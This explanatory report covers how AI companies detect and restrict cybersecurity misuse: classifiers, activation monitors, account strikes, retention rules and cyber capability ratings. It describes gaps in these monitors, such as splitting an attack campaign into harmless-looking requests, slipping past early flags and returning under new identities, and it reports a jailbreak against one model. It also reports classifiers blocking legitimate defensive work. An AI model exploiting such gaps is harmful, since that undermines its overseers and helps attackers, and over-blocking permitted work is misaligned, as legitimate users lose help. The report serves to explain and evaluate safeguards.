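# How AI companies flag and restrict accounts for high-risk cybersecurity use

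## Why AI companies flag cybersecurity use

Companies that sell access to AI models watch for customers who use them for dangerous cybersecurity work, and restrict what some of those customers can do. This is hard because protecting a computer system and breaking into one take much the same work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer would type this to find weaknesses to repair, but an intruder who has obtained someone else's program can type the same request to find a way in.

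A defender and an attacker who ask a model to list the flaws in some code need the same answer, which covers where each flaw is, what input triggers it and how much damage it could do. Calling it "my code" is weak evidence of ownership, since anyone can paste an open-source project's code into a chat. Asking for a working exploit, meaning code or input that takes advantage of a flaw, doesn't prove malicious intent either. It looks worse than asking for a list, but professional testers write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model OpenAI released in February, includes exploitation among the legitimate uses the company supports. It forbids such work when the user has malicious intent, lacks the system owner's authorisation or goes beyond it. Those conditions depend on facts about the user and the owner, which a user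 can lie about in a message.

Security specialists call this kind of work dual use because it is useful for both attack and defence. The term covers much of the profession, including penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find the weak points), scanning large numbers of machines, and taking malicious software apart to see how it works. New Zealand's government cyber security centre, the NCSC, warned that AI models able to find software flaws efficiently would help developers but also let attackers exploit those flaws faster and on a larger scale.

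Companies first sort requests or responses into risk categories with a classifier, an automated system that is often an AI model. A flag marks a request, session or account as suspected high-risk cybersecurity use. A false positive is legitimate use that the system wrongly flags, such as a programmer checking their own code. A false negative is harmful use that it misses, such as an intruder's. Making a classifier more sensitive usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives. OpenAI accepted that tradeoff in February and acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes stop low-risk work.

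A company can also flag only the requests that run on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it elsewhere, so the developer never sees the requests. In February, OpenAI said it expected such models to be good at cybersecurity soon too, and argued that its own models should therefore strengthen defenders from the outset. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by six to ten months. It found a narrower gap in later tests.

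### Blocking a request and acting against an account

After flagging cybersecurity use, a company can act on the request or on the person who made it. If it blocks the request, the model refuses or a filter withholds the answer, and only that exchange is affected. A milder option is fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, chose fallback when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When a classifier detects a request in a restricted area such as cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice of the switch.

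Account-level enforcement, which OpenAI called "a relatively coarse-grained tool", affects everything the user does afterwards. OpenAI keeps a running assessment of each account's risk, using strikes and, in some high-risk cases, human review. It may then send a warning, cut off the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. A mistaken ban can do more harm than a mistakenly blocked answer because it can also take away a programmer's work that has nothing to do with security.

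The argument for considering an account's history comes from how serious attacks unfold. OpenAI found that the gravest risk lay in campaigns, which are sustained operations that combine many steps over time, and that single actions were a poor basis for judging that risk. An attacker can split a campaign into steps that each look harmless. A company that judges every message alone will miss some of those campaigns, and the account's history is one of the few places where the pattern could appear.

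The two kinds of measure have since become less distinct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained GPT-6 Astra itself to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it had flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore send Astra the same request and get different answers because of their earlier activity.

### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

The current restrictions grew out of a fast improvement in models' hacking ability in late 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking puzzles that August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI published the scores in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) and said it would plan as though each new model could reach "High" cyber capability, a level in its Preparedness Framework. The company uses this policy to grade dangerous capabilities and decide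 what protections a model needs before release.

A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. It can do this either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for the first time. It did so as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, though it had no definitive evidence of this. OpenAI based the decision on three tests, each with a threshold that any High model should pass. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, although it did little better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on two of them. It matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional-level hacking puzzles and scored 90%, up from 87%, on a benchmark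 of real flaws in web applications. It improved clearly on simulated network attacks, solving 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

That is fairly thin evidence that the model can attack real, defended organisations, as OpenAI openly acknowledged. One success in sixteen attempts counted as solving a scenario, and the simulated networks were easier targets than a hardened network with defenders who might interrupt the attack. Irregular, a security company that tested the model separately, found that it completed none of the scenarios in a suite of multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High rating as a conservative posture for deployment.

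The rating still affected customers immediately. OpenAI began sending some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and told frequent users of high-risk functions that they would have to verify their identity to keep using them. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that the company also held back full access through its API, which lets other software call a model automatically. OpenAI later extended High-level protections from a specialised coding product to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

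"Critical" is the level above. OpenAI set out two conditions in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and either one is enough:

- Working without human help, the model can find zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers do not yet know about) and build exploits that work. It has to manage this at every level of severity, and across many well-protected critical systems that are in actual use.
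- When a person supplies only the general goal, the model can invent a new way of attacking a hardened target and carry the attack through from start to finish.

In practice, a Critical model differs from a High one mostly in how little the human has to contribute. A High model removes obstacles that slow attackers down. With a Critical model, someone who lacks the skill to plan an attack might only need to name the target.

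OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, then still in development. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. The evidence was much stronger than it had been for the High rating in February. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of building exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones from V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with its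 most advanced cyber abilities closed to the general public.

Outside testing broadly supports that judgement, with some limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reported that Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra averaged 59% on the multi-stage attack suite that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so a Critical rating does not mean that the model can break into every well-defended system.

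OpenAI also prepared for the risk that the model might take unauthorised actions by itself. It added a second monitor that watches Astra's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. This monitor may therefore stop a customer's work even when OpenAI does not suspect the customer of misuse. OpenAI warned that its checks on customers and on the model could both interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

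Anthropic gave similar reasons for its restrictions. It judged that its Mythos class of models could make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper, and in April 2026 it limited the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of defenders and providers of critical software. In June it followed with Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected defenders. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted, so how a customer can use the model in cybersecurity depends largely on classifiers and on who the customer is.

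### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The most demanding public test of these abilities so far came from AISI on 1 December 2026. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network and would take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

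The new range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but AISI explained in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that nobody had deliberately planted one in this range. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details for its Windows systems. Its only instruction was to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research section's chief administrator account.

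*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models passed the test. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two, passed in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra passed in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

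Several conditions made the job easier than a real attack by a member of the public would be:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. The result therefore measures what the safeguards are there to hold back, and an ordinary customer would have had to get past refusals and classifiers first.
- Automated protection software was running, but the network had no active defenders. Fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed, and the test could not show whether a security team would have caught the models.
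- A mistake in the router's settings gave the models extra starting access. They could fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, listed further limits of the test. One Windows defence was off for technical reasons, the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. However, AISI noted that the models might have done better with a larger budget or a human steering them. AISI concluded that the findings support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. That seems a fair reading of the second condition for Critical, though the evidence comes from a single artificial network.

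AI cyber capabilities are improving so quickly that a restriction designed for one model may be badly out of date by the next release. In eight months, models went from partial success on a weakly defended network to complete success on a hardened one. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had already estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. The previous November, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

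### Main restrictions and access programmes of 2026

- 5 February: OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with High-level safeguards and launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for verified defenders.
- April: Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders only.
- 7 May: OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted security professionals, according to infosecge.pages.dev's *The AI cyber race* (2026).
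- June: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with fallback and offered Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, then suspended access to both.
- July: Fable returned; a personal blog, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), attributes the suspension to the US government.
- 7 August: OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.
- 1 September: OpenAI rated Astra Critical.
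- 3 September: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with advanced cyber work open at first to a small group of testers and later to members of Daybreak Blue, a tier of its defender programme.
- October: Anthropic moved its Cyber Verification Program, for verified security professionals, to three tiers.
- November: OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, also with a Critical rating, as Constantin reported.

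## Deciding which activity to restrict

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the categories they use to decide what their classifiers should flag. The companies agree on the extremes. Both put ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, in their worst category, and neither objects to a programmer fixing a known bug. They differ on much of the work in between, including a lot of what professional security testers do.

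OpenAI published three categories in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic published four in July, when it made Claude Fable 5 available again.

| Level of concern | OpenAI, February 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | **Harmful actions:** working malware, theft of login details, taking data out of a system, destructive acts, or several exploits chained together, on someone else's systems | **Prohibited use:** ransomware and other malware, ways of spreading it, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software, removing stolen data, attacks on the internet's core infrastructure |
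| High | **High-risk dual use:** complex exploitation, vulnerability research by an AI agent, large-scale scanning, attack toolkits used on well-defended systems | **High-risk dual use:** penetration testing, writing exploits, getting around a login, moving from one hacked machine to the next, security tests of industrial, telecoms or payment systems |
| Low | **Low-risk dual use:** legitimate or educational security work that could plausibly help an attacker | **Low-risk dual use:** scanning publicly reachable systems, collecting public information about networks or people, testing encryption protocols for research |
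| None | No category listed | **Benign use:** secure coding, debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart, security training |

OpenAI designed its scheme around the attacks it feared most, which were long campaigns of espionage, coercion, disruption or large-scale theft. It distinguished these from "conventional cyber abuse" such as phishing and basic malware. It classes a request as harmful action, rather than high-risk dual use, when the request would enable unauthorised or destructive acts on a third party's systems, so the classification depends on the target as well as the technique. OpenAI seems to have restricted more than this in training. It taught GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse operational help with creating malware, stealing credentials and chaining exploits, so a tester who wants malware for a laboratory machine may well be refused just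 as a criminal would be.

OpenAI's usage policy is broader than its categories. Customers may not use its services to help compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information systems, which means reading data they have no right to see, tampering with it or taking a system offline. The ban also covers planning or simulating activity that harms others or exceeds the user's authority, even if the user calls it testing or research. OpenAI may also act against high-risk dual use when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation towards harm.

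Anthropic started by asking whether each activity helps attackers or defenders more. It prohibits activities that do little to help defenders directly, are plainly criminal or could add to very serious harm, because, it says, all of them offer far more to attackers than to defenders. For example, a company's own security staff have little use for a tool that wipes the company's disks. For high-risk dual use, Anthropic accepts that whether the use is good or bad depends on who is doing the work and with whose permission.

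Anthropic also deliberately excludes some misconduct from its cyber classifiers, including fraud without malware, cheating in games, solving CAPTCHAs, and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. It blocks some of these with separate classifiers and doesn't regard others as harmful.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use the label "high-risk dual use", but they treated requests in that category very differently. Anthropic intended Fable 5 to block them for everyone until it could better limit access to people it knew to be legitimate. OpenAI's February rules gave any logged-in user access to high-risk capabilities by default, subject to monitoring and to the identity check for frequent users. OpenAI was less clear about how the model itself behaved. In one passage it said it trained the model to complete dual-use requests, and in another it said the model withheld the high-risk details. OpenAI moved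 closer to Anthropic's position in September, when it restricted the release of GPT-6 Astra.

With low-risk dual use, Anthropic expects to allow many requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin.

### Finding vulnerabilities

Looking for flaws in software is the hardest activity to classify. Anthropic argues for allowing it because reporting a flaw helps the people who can repair it more than those who might exploit it. Security specialists have long held this view about flaws that people find and disclose responsibly, and the US government shares it. However, attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report, or work out the flaw by studying the patch. Anthropic therefore decided to block the automatic generation of exploits but allow some searching for flaws.

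Anthropic aimed to block Fable 5 from "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. Public access to this would give attackers a new capability. When many other models can find a flaw, attackers can use one of those instead, so blocking Fable 5 mostly hurts the people who would have fixed it.

Under this rule, which activity is restricted changes as other tools improve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would rate as serious. The same discovery would rate zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

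Someone reported a technique that got Fable 5 to find several vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Before bringing the model back, Anthropic gave the same work to other models and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which the safeguards had been blocking out of caution.

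That was a sensible way to judge an incident afterwards, but the rule is much harder to apply when a request arrives. A programmer who asks for a review of a file doesn't know whether it contains an obvious mistake or a subtle one that only the best model would find, and the classifier can't detect the difference either. The rule also ties what a company may release to what its competitors release, so if every developer adopted it, the least cautious one would set the limit for all of them. Anthropic could fairly reply that refusing a request protects nobody if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

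Later in July, Anthropic adopted a simpler rule for a new model, Claude Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (24 July 2026) describes how Anthropic allowed every user to search source code for vulnerabilities but continued to block the same search in compiled binaries. Source code is the text that programmers write. A compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs, and makers of commercial software often give customers only the binary. Anthropic reasoned that finding bugs in source code is a core part of developing software securely, while people who search binaries are more often attackers who lack the source. It acknowledged that some people have innocent reasons to search a binary.

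SecurityWeek reported the same division and added that penetration testing and exploit generation remained blocked. Anthropic expected the Opus 5 classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The new rule can't account for all of that expected drop, because Anthropic also reduced false positives on ordinary defensive work.

The new line is easier to apply, since a classifier can usually distinguish source code from a binary, but it only roughly separates attackers from defenders. Attackers can download the source of any open-source program, and a company checking a product it has bought may have only the binary. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a page for security professionals, described the permitted activity as finding vulnerabilities "in your own source code", a condition that the model can't check.

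The source-code rule is also hard to reconcile with the earlier test of what other models can find. Anthropic ran Opus 5 with its safeguards off on a set of open-source programs. Opus 5 at least caused a crash through a memory error in 79.4% of the targets, compared with 38.5% for the older Opus 4.8 and 80% for the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had therefore given the public a model about as good at finding bugs as the one it reserved for selected defenders. Opus 5 was much weaker at turning flaws into attacks, producing 4 complete exploits to Mythos 5's 13. That difference makes the decision easier to defend, provided that the block on writing exploits holds.

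Anthropic then extended the rule to a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1. The model's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, states that all users may use it to search source code, although the underlying model had produced 17 complete exploits on the same test. Anthropic also permits Fable 5.1 to patch a flaw and to write an input that demonstrates the flaw. When the security firm Gray Swan tested the model on 24 files with known flaws, its automated attacker obtained some such inputs but no working exploit. An input of this kind may only crash the program, which falls short of an exploit, but producing one is often the first step in writing an exploit.

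### Eight everyday requests

Neither company has ruled on these exact requests, so several placements below are inferences from the published definitions. The placements use OpenAI's categories from February 2026 and Anthropic's from July, with later changes noted.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Do they agree? | Context that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a known flaw | Low-risk at most | Benign | Yes | Very little |
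| Take a malware sample apart to see how it works | Probably high-risk | Benign | No | A request to improve the sample or help it spread |
| Test the login page of one's own website | Low-risk for simple checks, high-risk for a complex attack | Benign for secure coding, high-risk for guessing passwords or bypassing the login | Mostly | Who owns the site, and whether they agreed |
| Write an exploit to prove that a bug is real | High-risk | High-risk | On the label, but not on the default treatment | The owner's permission, and whether the company has verified the user |
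| Search one's own source code for unknown flaws | High-risk if an agent does extended research, otherwise low-risk | Low-risk or high-risk in July, depending on other models; open to all on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 | Not since late July | Whether the code really belongs to the user |
| Search a compiled program for flaws | As for source code | Blocked on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 | Partly | Whether the company has verified the user |
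| Scan thousands of public-facing servers | High-risk | Low-risk | No | The scale, and what the user does with the results |
| Get a test tool past antivirus software in an authorised exercise | Probably high-risk | Prohibited | No | Permission matters to OpenAI; Anthropic made no exception for it in July |

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree most clearly over malware analysis. Anthropic called it benign, while OpenAI listed it among the uses of its programme for verified defenders, which exists to provide high-risk capabilities, so OpenAI presumably considers it more dangerous. This may be because someone who understands malware well enough to stop it also knows a good deal about how to build a better version.

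OpenAI treats large-scale scanning as high-risk because an attack campaign can start by sweeping the internet for vulnerable machines. Anthropic puts scanning of publicly accessible systems in its low-risk class and doesn't mention scale. Researchers run such scans to measure how many machines have a particular flaw, but criminals also use them to find victims.

Authorisation would settle many of these cases if the companies could verify it. A firm that signs a contract for a penetration test makes the work lawful, and OpenAI's policy uses that permission to distinguish legitimate testing from abuse. Under Anthropic's rules, permission made no such difference for ordinary Fable 5 users. The rules were meant to block a tester with a signed contract as well as an intruder who invented one, though the tester could use a different model through Anthropic's verification programme.

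### Where the categories go wrong

Even specialists working from the same definitions don't always agree. OpenAI listed this among the risks it had not eliminated, noting that training and calibration reduce the disagreement but do not remove it. It had also recruited outside testers to find content that its monitor should have blocked but didn't. The testers spent 2,151 hours probing the boundary of what should be blocked and submitted 279 reports. OpenAI counted a report as a genuine miss only if two expert labellers agreed, and 132 met that standard. In the other 147, more than half the total, the testers were either wrong about where the boundary lay or unable to convince two experts. These aren't all disagreements, since the monitor may have been right in many of them.

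Companies also change these definitions while they are in use. OpenAI revised its policy on what counts as high-risk or harmful around the time of that testing, so the results describe an older version of the rules. In early July, Anthropic meant to block programmers' requests for Fable 5 to hunt for a difficult bug, but by the end of the month it allowed the same request to Opus 5. A user who was refused earlier may not know that the rule has changed.

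Published categories don't always match what customers experience. In July, Anthropic listed taking malware apart as benign and attributed any blocks on benign work to its safety margin. In October, it warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and advised professionals whose work was being blocked to apply for verification. Both statements can be true, because a classifier can block work that its makers consider harmless, but analysts could not rely much on the "benign" category to tell them whether their work would be allowed.

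The most serious problem is that Anthropic's prohibited class included techniques that defenders routinely use. The company admitted this in July, giving as examples defence evasion (getting past software meant to detect intruders) and data exfiltration (moving data out of a system). To test its detection software, a security team has to trigger it and then try to evade it. Anthropic prohibited both techniques anyway because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

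That is a reason for caution, but Anthropic gave a slightly different reason for the class as a whole, which was that defenders gain much less than attackers. The first reason fits even less well with Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a support page from before the October changes, which defined prohibited use as activity that is almost always malicious and has "little to no legitimate defensive application". A company's test of its own alarms doesn't meet that definition, though ransomware does. In February, OpenAI had instead named investigating detection evasion as a legitimate use for verified defenders.

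Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. A later version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists activities that the company forbids even to verified professionals: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system until it stops working), physical-world damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Most of these are harms, whereas July's list consisted largely of techniques. The new list is not exhaustive, so some kinds of evasion may still be prohibited. But Anthropic now lets approved testing teams imitate real attackers and develop offensive tools, and both probably require some of the techniques it prohibited in July.

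## Detecting it in messages and across an account

To apply its categories, a company must sort messages as they arrive, and customers send far too many for people to read. OpenAI relies on a series of automated checks and has people review some of the most serious cases. It described the whole sequence in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex and added to it in July and September.

GPT-5.3-Codex works inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can edit a user's files and run commands. In a single session, a programmer might ask Codex to check an online shop's login code for mistakes, then to write an exploit for a mistake it finds, and finally to use the exploit to copy the customer list from another company's server.

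### From one request to a strike

The first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk work, so it should review the login code. It should refuse to steal the customer list. Its response to the exploit request is harder to predict because OpenAI has described how the model treats such requests inconsistently. If the model withholds the high-risk details, it might explain and fix the flaw without providing a working attack.

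Training sometimes fails, and users can trick a model into answering. OpenAI therefore runs a separate monitor on the user's prompts, the model's responses and its tool calls, which are the commands and other actions an agent carries out. A monitor that read only the prompts would miss a lot, because a user can type "carry on" while the agent scans a network.

The monitor starts with a fast topical classifier, which determines only whether the content concerns cybersecurity. All three of the programmer's requests would probably count, including the innocent one. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 90% of the cybersecurity content in a sample resembling real traffic, as identified by synthetic labels. The monitor does no further checks on content the classifier misses.

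Content that qualifies goes to a slower model called the safety reasoner, which determines which of OpenAI's risk categories it falls into and therefore whether the user may see the response. Running a reasoning model on every message would presumably be slow and expensive, which would explain why the quick check comes first. In the example, the reasoner should classify the code review as low-risk, the exploit as high-risk dual use and the theft as a harmful action.

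OpenAI can respond to a high-risk result by sending the traffic to a less capable model. It also searches the results for signs of advanced attackers and tracks each account's overall risk through strikes. A flagged Codex session triggers a deeper automated analysis, and a person also reviews it in certain high-risk cases. Both reviews cover how much real-world harm the account's activity could cause and what the user seems to intend. An attempt to use an exploit on someone else's server is much stronger evidence of intent than the exploit alone.

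OpenAI did not say how many strikes lead to a review or a sanction, only that the thresholds vary between products and will change. Publishing exact numbers would help honest users know how close they are to the limits, but it would also show attackers how much they could do before anyone looked.

Strikes count only the requests that the monitor flags, so a user who splits a campaign into small, low-risk requests may keep a clean record. OpenAI calls this problem "mosaic decomposition" and describes it as under-studied. False alarms add work for the automated systems and the reviewers, which OpenAI warned could delay the detection of truly malicious users.

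### Classifiers that read the model's activations

The February monitor worked on what the user and the model wrote and did. In July, OpenAI added classifiers that work on the model's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text and produces an answer. These classifiers learn to recognise patterns in the numbers that tend to come before harmful content. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company described the process:

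1. An activation classifier detects a pattern suggesting that the model may be about to write something harmful.
2. The system stops sending the answer to the user.
3. A separate check determines whether the content really is harmful.
4. If it is harmful, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, the answer continues.

This lets OpenAI stop an answer partway through. Activation classifiers may also be harder to fool with odd wording, because an attacker still has to make the request clear enough for the model to carry out, and the model's activations may then reveal what it is doing. But the patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune separate classifiers for each. It used them for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, and the cheaper Terra, but not for Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three.

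OpenAI still scans every conversation with the older monitor. For Sol and Terra, it now uses both kinds of classifier at the topical stage, and a flag from any of them sends the content to the safety reasoner. This should catch more than either kind would alone, but each extra classifier adds false alarms.

The monitor can be useful without catching every message. OpenAI reasoned that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with an AI agent, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange will spend far more effort and get worse results. OpenAI therefore concentrated on blocking universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. This argument is convincing for a long campaign but weaker for someone who wants a single piece of exploit code and needs to get past the monitor only once.

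### How earlier flags affect later requests

By the summer, OpenAI had explained on a help page that its systems might run additional checks on an account with a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that looked risky. The checks could apply to every request the account sent to Sol or Terra, whatever the subject, so a programmer who had been writing exploits might also wait longer for help with a spreadsheet.

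OpenAI planned to apply these checks across Codex and ChatGPT, so that activity in one could affect requests in the other. The checks are temporary but have no fixed length. They end when the account's recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria and a waiting period has passed. New activity that looks risky can extend that period. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a later version of the page, states that a notice about a check does not in itself mean that the company has found a violation. The notice comes from an automated system, and a person may not have reviewed the account.

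OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts cover most of the dual-use work that Astra would normally help with. OpenAI also gave its monitoring systems more context on those accounts. With enough context, a monitor could connect a request on Monday for a map of a company's network with a request on Thursday for an exploit that works on one of its machines.

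This partly addresses split-up attacks, which OpenAI recognised could also spread over several sessions, accounts, products and tools. But OpenAI described using the wider context as a measure for accounts it already considers higher risk, so an attacker who avoids the early flags may also avoid the closer monitoring. OpenAI has other automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and these may find some of these attackers.

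These additions don't cover every new model. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models it released later in September, the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

### Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic also runs classifiers beside its models, and a flag from one of them can send a Claude Fable 5 request to an older model. According to the research firm Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), the classifiers cover biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity, and Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions fell back to another model.

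Anthropic combines these immediate checks with offline monitoring, analysing stored conversations for new kinds of attack, new jailbreaks and abuse spread over several requests. It also controls access, lifting some safeguards only for the approved users of Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic must have some way of linking requests to find abuse spread over several of them. But Forrester describes nothing like OpenAI's strikes or its category of higher-risk accounts, so customers who rely on that analysis would not know whether a blocked request could affect how Anthropic treats them later. OpenAI has told its users that this can happen, though it has not disclosed the thresholds.

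Forrester also pointed out that businesses can't adjust the Anthropic safeguards they depend on. Anthropic decides what the classifiers cover and how sensitive they are, so a customer's security team can't loosen them for its own staff.

### Stored conversations and human review

An AI company needs some record of last week's requests to compare them with today's. Many businesses don't want their AI provider to keep one, because their prompts may contain trade secrets or clients' personal details. Some negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their prompts and responses.

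In June 2026, Anthropic ended zero retention for its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It now keeps all prompts and responses for 30 days, even when customers use the models through another company's platform. Forrester noted that this overrides existing zero-retention agreements and that customers cannot opt out. Subscribers to the consumer plans Pro and Max noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their data for a period.

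Anthropic promised to use the retained data only for safety and not to train new Claude models on it. It logs every time a person views the data, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. One of its stated aims is to reduce false positives, so the stored conversations may also help customers whose work the classifiers keep blocking. But if an attack campaign lasts several months, Anthropic may have deleted the data on the early steps by the time the later ones look suspicious.

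Forrester also raised the possibility of government access, noting that the 30-day period matches one in a White House executive order. The match is weak evidence of a connection, because the order describes a voluntary system for sharing new models with the government before release, which is very different from handing over customers' conversations.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers, describes a different compromise for customers who use the company's specialised cybersecurity models through the API. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off a customer's access to the model. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual requests that look suspicious. The customer's software then receives an error, sometimes after part of the answer has arrived.

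OpenAI did not explain why it treats these customers differently. The likely reason is that it has less to examine afterwards, so it has to make more decisions immediately. It must still keep some tally of their activity, since it applies thresholds to that activity over time. A law firm with strict confidentiality duties might well accept a few more interruptions to keep its prompts out of storage, but under Anthropic's rule it would have to use a weaker model.

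Stored text also helps human reviewers. They cannot easily tell a penetration tester from a thief if they see only that an account received several flags, but the conversation may mention a contract, a client or a victim. The lack of stored text can also affect users. OpenAI warned that it cannot always explain in detail why it paused or ended a conversation, because it keeps its zero-retention promises when it monitors Astra for unauthorised actions by the model.

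### Telling end users apart

Many of OpenAI's API customers build products for other people. A company might offer a coding assistant to thousands of programmers and send all their requests to OpenAI through its own account. Without further information, OpenAI can't tell whether a thousand questions about exploits came from one person or a thousand.

OpenAI's solution is the safety identifier, a field where the customer can enter a value unique to the end user on each request. A code would work as well as a name, so the customer shouldn't have to reveal the user's identity. OpenAI can then attribute suspicious requests to one user and restrict only that user, after human review and warnings. If the customer hasn't set up identifiers, OpenAI may cut off the entire organisation because of one user's actions.

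The identifier's reliability depends on the customer that assigns it. If a product gives out a new identifier whenever someone signs up with a new email address, a blocked user can return within minutes. In *Safety checks*, a guide to its rules on biology and chemistry, OpenAI asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The same weakness exists in cybersecurity, and OpenAI also faces it directly. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it listed the return of banned users under new identities among the remaining risks.

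Some API requests also lack a lasting identifier for the conversation. When this happens with Astra, OpenAI can still check each request for unauthorised actions by the model. But it cannot link the requests in sequence or automatically pause the conversation, so it loses much of the context that its newer safeguards depend on.

### Flags that developers report as mistakes

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned developers and security professionals that the monitors might affect their work while the company adjusted the classifiers. Users of Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, have since reported many such cases on the code-sharing site GitHub, in numbered fault reports called issues.

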